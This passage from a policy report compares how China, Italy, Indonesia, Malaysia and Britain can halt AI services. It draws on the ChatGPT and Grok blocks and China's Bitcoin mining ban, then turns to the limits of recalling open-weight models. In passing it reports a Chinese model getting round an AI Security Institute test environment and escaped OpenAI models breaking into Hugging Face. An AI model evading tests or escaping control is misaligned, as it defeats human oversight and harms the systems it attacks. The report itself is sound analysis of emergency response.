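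In practice, a senior official would probably phone the company, and the company would probably obey. But the published rules don't specify which agency prevails if the CAC, the police and the industry ministry disagree, how long an order lasts, or what evidence would justify restarting the model. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also left the last two questions open.

The Chinese government also can't recall a model with a phone call once people have downloaded it. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The government has unusual power over Chinese companies, but it gives up much of its power over their best models by letting the companies release the weights.

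### Direct orders and slow laws

Supporters of centralisation can point to how readily Chinese authorities command firms. In spring 2026 China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of the AI agent maker Manus and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Earlier that year an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. A government vulnerability database listed a warning about it in February, and by mid-March central regulators had moved to restrict it at state-owned firms and government agencies. China's computer emergency centre warned that OpenClaw could misread an instruction and delete a user's emails and core business data.

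Both actions were fast compared with ordinary regulation, but neither is a very demanding test of emergency response. Unwinding a purchase doesn't require anyone to stop a machine, and the OpenClaw limits applied to organisations the state already runs. Local governments had also helped spread the software that the central government then had to restrict.

China has few veto points, but it has not moved quickly to pass an AI law. The State Council listed one in its 2023 and 2024 work plans. Its 2026 plan called for faster progress, but outside experts were still circulating drafts in October. As with Britain's kill switch, the government could have passed a law but hasn't. One reason may be that ministers can already give companies orders, so they have little to gain from putting their powers into law. Another may be that China wants its AI industry to grow, and its current rules favour developers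 by exempting research and open-source releases.

### Who tells Beijing

Wuhan's three-week delay in 2020 is the best-known case of Chinese officials holding back bad news, but cases in regulated technology are closer parallels to an AI emergency. In October 2017 drug regulators in Jilin province began investigating Changchun Changsheng, a vaccine maker that had sold more than 250,000 substandard doses of a vaccine for infants. They announced a penalty in July 2018, after national inspectors had found that the company was falsifying records for a different vaccine. The public was outraged, and Xi condemned the company. Police detained its chairwoman within days, and in October regulators fined it 9.1 billion yuan. The provincial regulators had acted slowly, but once the leadership was paying attention, the response was quicker and harsher than most democracies could manage.

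Companies may also fail to report without meaning to hide anything. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. A new rule gave companies two days to report such flaws to the industry ministry, but the ministry heard about this one from another source about two weeks later. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The firm had arguably done the right thing for everyone who used Log4j. Its punishment taught other firms to tell the government promptly, and may also have made them more careful about telling foreigners.

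The new reporting measures are meant to give operators less reason to hide incidents. An operator that took reasonable precautions, reported on time and followed its emergency plan may get a lighter penalty or none. That should encourage operators to report accidents, but less so when they know they were careless.

The Chinese government depends heavily on researchers to report problems with AI. The law professor Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and instead rely on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". China also hasn't proposed independent monitors inside its AI companies. A survey by Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind *AI Safety in China*, found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published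 results of risk tests. American developers aren't especially open either, but they work among journalists and rivals who can publish what they find.

Attention from top leaders both helps and hinders China's emergency planning for AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI, and AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that the language of the 2026 plan closely follows his. Few American presidents could get their wording into national policy so reliably. That same influence is why officials have put so much of their effort into controlling forbidden content, which the leadership has worried about longest. Warnings about risks the leaders aren't watching for take longer to reach them.

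### The case for openness

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, then a master's student at Oxford's school of government, disputes the claim that democracies are too slow for AI. She concedes that China could decide on a Monday to adopt a model and have it running nationwide by Friday, but argues that such speed multiplies mistakes when nobody can challenge them. She cites Chinese Covid apps that wrongly confined people to their homes. She also argues that democracies benefit from free research, competitive markets and allies who trust one another's institutions.

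The argument about mistakes is the strongest of these, and it applies as much to switching a model off as to adopting one. Her claim that China increasingly struggles to match Western models has held up poorly. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The point about allies also looks weaker since Washington cut off British evaluators, along with everyone else, in June.

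Open weights give China some of the scrutiny that its press can't provide. British testers didn't need a Chinese official's permission to examine Kimi K3 and report what it did. But no one can recall the weights after their release, so openness makes problems easier to detect and harder to contain.

### How far people in China trust their government

China does not easily fit the argument that centralised governments act faster but lose public trust. It scored about twice as high as France and Japan on Edelman's broad trust index, and surveys about government alone show a similar gap. In the 2017–2018 World Values Survey, about 95% of people in China expressed confidence in the national government, compared with about a third of Americans. Pew found an even lower figure for Americans, 17%, in September 2025, though it asked a different question.

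People in China also trust some levels of government more than others. In a 2016 survey by Harvard's Ash Center, more than 90% were satisfied with the central government but only about 70% with their township. In the United States, people usually trust local government more than the federal government. If Chinese citizens blame local officials for failures, the central government keeps its reputation, and local officials have one more reason to keep quiet about problems.

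People may not tell pollsters the truth. A list experiment gets around this by letting them answer without revealing their own view. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. People in the first group see, for example, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the second see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Someone who answers "three" does not reveal which three. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.8, the difference of 0.7 means about 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

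Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four list experiments online in China and reported in 2019 that support was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that more than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in list experiments. They regard the list results as upper limits, because some people may not trust the list either.

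The method is imprecise, and careless answers distort it. If answers typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 1,000 people give an estimate with a margin of about nine points either way, while a direct question to the same 2,000 people has a margin of about two. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and that difference looks like 50% support. Carelessness therefore pulls high support down towards half, whether or not anyone is afraid, but half the sample would have to answer at random to turn a true 90% into 70%.

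Even 50% is well above the level surveys find in the United States, although the questions differ and Americans have little to fear from saying they distrust Washington. So the premise fails for China and the United States, and it would be unsafe to assume it for other countries. If millions of people had to follow an order for weeks, the quarter or so who hide their views would be a problem for Chinese leaders as well as for pollsters, because leaders can't easily tell how many people obey out of conviction. Some of those who didn't revealed themselves only when they protested with blank sheets of paper in November 2022.

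## Bans that many people could evade: ChatGPT, Grok and Bitcoin mining

A phone call would probably stop a Chinese company's AI service, and a letter stopped two of Anthropic's models. Neither would be enough to stop a dangerous model already running on thousands of machines with different owners. No government seems to have tried to recall an AI model in that situation. The nearest evidence comes from bans that people could evade, including Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, the blocks on the chatbot Grok in January 2026 and China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021.

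### Italy suspends ChatGPT

AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities limit or ban such processing. The president signed the order alone as an urgent measure, and the authority's board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

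The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy itself. One official could act this fast because the European Parliament and the member governments had approved this power in 2016. But the order didn't explain why the matter couldn't wait for the board to meet, which drew criticism in Italy.

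The Garante handled the end of the ban better than the US government did in June 2026. In April, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, it published a list of conditions and promised to suspend the order if OpenAI met them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age.

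### What Italian programmers did

The ban cut off Italy overnight while its neighbours kept access, so economists could measure its effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after, and looked for changes in Italy that didn't also appear in Austria, France and Spain.

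Overall output didn't change significantly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, possibly because they stopped spending time on the chatbot's faulty code. But the ban cut the share of users who closed an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported problem or task, by about a third from its normal level of 1.4% a day.

An earlier version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian output fell by about half for two days. That figure was based only on releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The later paper replaced it. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, estimates an immediate drop of 8.7%. Since the estimates differ even in direction, the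 safest reading is that the average effect on programmers was small.

Italians also looked for ways round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on the first working day, on an index from 0 to 100, and were 21 points higher on average over that week. Tor is a network that hides a user's location, and its bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to detect. The number of people using bridges rose by about 9%, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

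These figures show that some people tried to evade the block, but not how many succeeded. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. The extra searches faded within days, which could mean that people had found a VPN or that they had given up.

None of these people were disobeying the Garante, because its order bound only OpenAI. The case is therefore weak evidence about legitimacy, but better evidence about how quickly people get around a national block. People could also manage without ChatGPT at the time, because it was four months old and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. AI use has grown enormously since then, so a similar block today would be harder on users and give many more of them a reason to evade it.

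### Grok in Southeast Asia and Europe

Around New Year 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia announced on 10 January that it would restrict access (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

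| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Indonesia | Grok in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from trigger to block | 12 days after the data breach | About two weeks after the images began to spread | About two weeks after the images began to spread |
| Length of block | 27 days | 22 days | 12 days |
| What the company did | More privacy information, a right to object, an age check | Written commitment, limits on some features | Extra preventive and security measures |
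| Evidence of evasion | More VPN searches and Tor use | No comparable study | No comparable study |

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok first and negotiated afterwards. Malaysia's regulator restored access after confirming that X had added safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Indonesia restored access "conditionally" in return for a written commitment, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*. X told the Indonesian ministry that it had restricted certain features, according to Republic World (2026). The ministry said it would reimpose the ban if it found violations. The Philippines, which had also briefly blocked Grok, got a promise from Musk's AI company, xAI, to exclude all pornographic content.

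It's hard to say how much of this the blocks achieved. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that xAI had done little about the problem when they began. On 14 January X announced that Grok would stop editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and the change applied to all users, not only those in Southeast Asia. By then the British media regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation, and X may have been more worried about losing the British market than the Indonesian one.

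The British and European authorities moved more slowly. The European Union opened its inquiry in late January, and in October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on an investigation it had begun nine months earlier. These governments all face elections, so democracy alone can't explain the difference. Legal procedure explains more of it, at least in Britain.

Ofcom needs a court order to block a service. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom must show that the service is still breaking its duties. Interim orders exist for urgent cases but require about as much evidence as full orders. Griffiths asks for a lower threshold and suggests a new power to make a company act at once where there is a risk of serious harm. He also wants court orders to extend automatically to mirror sites, which are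 copies of a blocked site at a new address.

The British court can refuse to block a site, a check that Indonesia's ministry doesn't face. This slows Britain down, but it also makes it harder for a minister to block a site that criticises the government. The power Griffiths suggests would be faster, and he accepts in his letter that it would need limits and safeguards.

### China's hidden Bitcoin miners

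Chinese Bitcoin miners who kept mining after the ban were breaking the rule themselves, unlike Italians who kept using ChatGPT. Miners compete to process Bitcoin transactions and win new coins, using specialised computers that use a great deal of electricity. In spring 2021 a committee of China's cabinet ordered a crackdown, which no legislature or court obstructed, and by June provinces were shutting mines down.

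The best figures are the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimates of each country's share of the world's mining power. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the figures up to April 2021, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) gives the later ones.

| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
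| July and August 2021 | About 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling for well over a year before the ban, so the ban did not cause the drop from 75.5% to 46%. But it did sharply reduce mining. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network fell to a low of about 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses at the winning number) per second on 27 June 2021. By December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban. Many miners had moved abroad. The American share rose from 22% in June to 35% in August, when Kazakhstan had 18%. Kazakhstan later suffered power cuts and cracked down on unregistered miners.

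Other miners stayed in China. China's share of mining power fell by about one percentage point from September to January, but the network was growing fast, so the Cambridge figures imply that mining power inside China rose from about 30 to about 40 exahashes per second. Underground miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

The estimates have serious limits. Cambridge based them on where miners' connections appeared to come from, as reported by four "pools", groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the winnings. In 2021 those pools covered about 37% of the network, and three of them had Chinese founders, so the sample may overstate China's share. Miners can also hide their location with a VPN or a proxy server in another country. The data placed 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although Cambridge knew of no significant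 mining in either.

The jump from zero to 22% in one month is also too fast to be real, because nobody could build that many hidden sites in that time. Cambridge thinks a good number of miners never stopped. They probably used foreign proxies in July and August to look as if they had left, then switched to local ones when they felt safer, because the slower foreign connections cost them money. If so, the Chinese government saw almost complete obedience in the data while many miners were disobeying.

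A highly centralised state with strong infrastructural power therefore closed the large, visible mines within weeks but left perhaps a fifth of the world's mining running in hiding. Mining pays every day, and in the compliance model set out earlier a large enough profit outweighs any likely sense of obligation, so it would be wrong to blame the evasion on low legitimacy. The government may also not have tried very hard to find the last miners, since Bitcoin was a policy problem rather than an emergency.

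### When anyone can download the model

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it offline the way the Anthropic models were taken offline in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also cannot monitor users or update safeguards, and that anyone can remove those safeguards. Italy encountered an early form of this problem in January 2025, when the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek. The order could restrict DeepSeek's own service, but not the copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

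How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. The three-month Chinese lag mentioned earlier comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka took an open model's score on a general ability index and found the first day a closed model on public sale had reached that score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026.

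The gap is wider in hacking, the ability that worried officials in June. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the strongest open-weight model. All these figures are measured from the day a closed model went on sale, and companies often have stronger models in private before that.

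Raschka's dates matter for assessing the June order because they show that less than five months after Claude Fable 5's launch, anyone could download a model with a higher general score. Ergo's score matches Fable 5's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had already beaten it when its weights came out on 4 November. If the lag in hacking holds at six or seven months, open-weight models will match Fable 5 there too around the turn of the year. That is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made this spring.

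The bans and the hardware that AI needs suggest what a government could do about such a model. Training an advanced model takes a data centre with many thousands of chips, which is at least as conspicuous as a large Bitcoin mine. Running one copy takes far less. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they need 550 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a single server with eight high-end AI chips. Such a server draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens and too little for an electricity company to notice.

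Larger operations are therefore easier to stop. An AI system running thousands of copies of itself would need a lot of hardware, most of which belongs to cloud companies that a government can order to act, while a criminal group needs only one server. Suppose 10,000 organisations have downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them delete it on request, a better response than China got from its miners. A hundred copies would remain, probably held by the people least willing to listen. High public trust would have helped persuade the other 9,900 organisations, but most of them would never have attacked anybody.

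An order could still slow a model's spread. People get most open-weight models from a few sites, chiefly Hugging Face, which hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Removing a model from that site would affect casual users within the hour, but anyone who had already downloaded the files would still have them, and copies would probably appear on mirror sites.

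The US government has so far not tried to ban Chinese AI models. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, officials considered security warnings and limits on government purchases as alternatives to an outright ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put the models' makers on its trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Its voluntary testing of new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones either (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

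A ban would also take the models away from defenders. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Defenders might gain more from the lag between closed and open models, which AISI describes as time to prepare. Once a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, a government has perhaps three to seven months to get hospitals, banks and power companies to repair their systems before others can download something similar. This requires cooperation from thousands of organisations that want to be safe, and a trusted government is much more likely to get it from them than from someone hiding a server to evade a ban.
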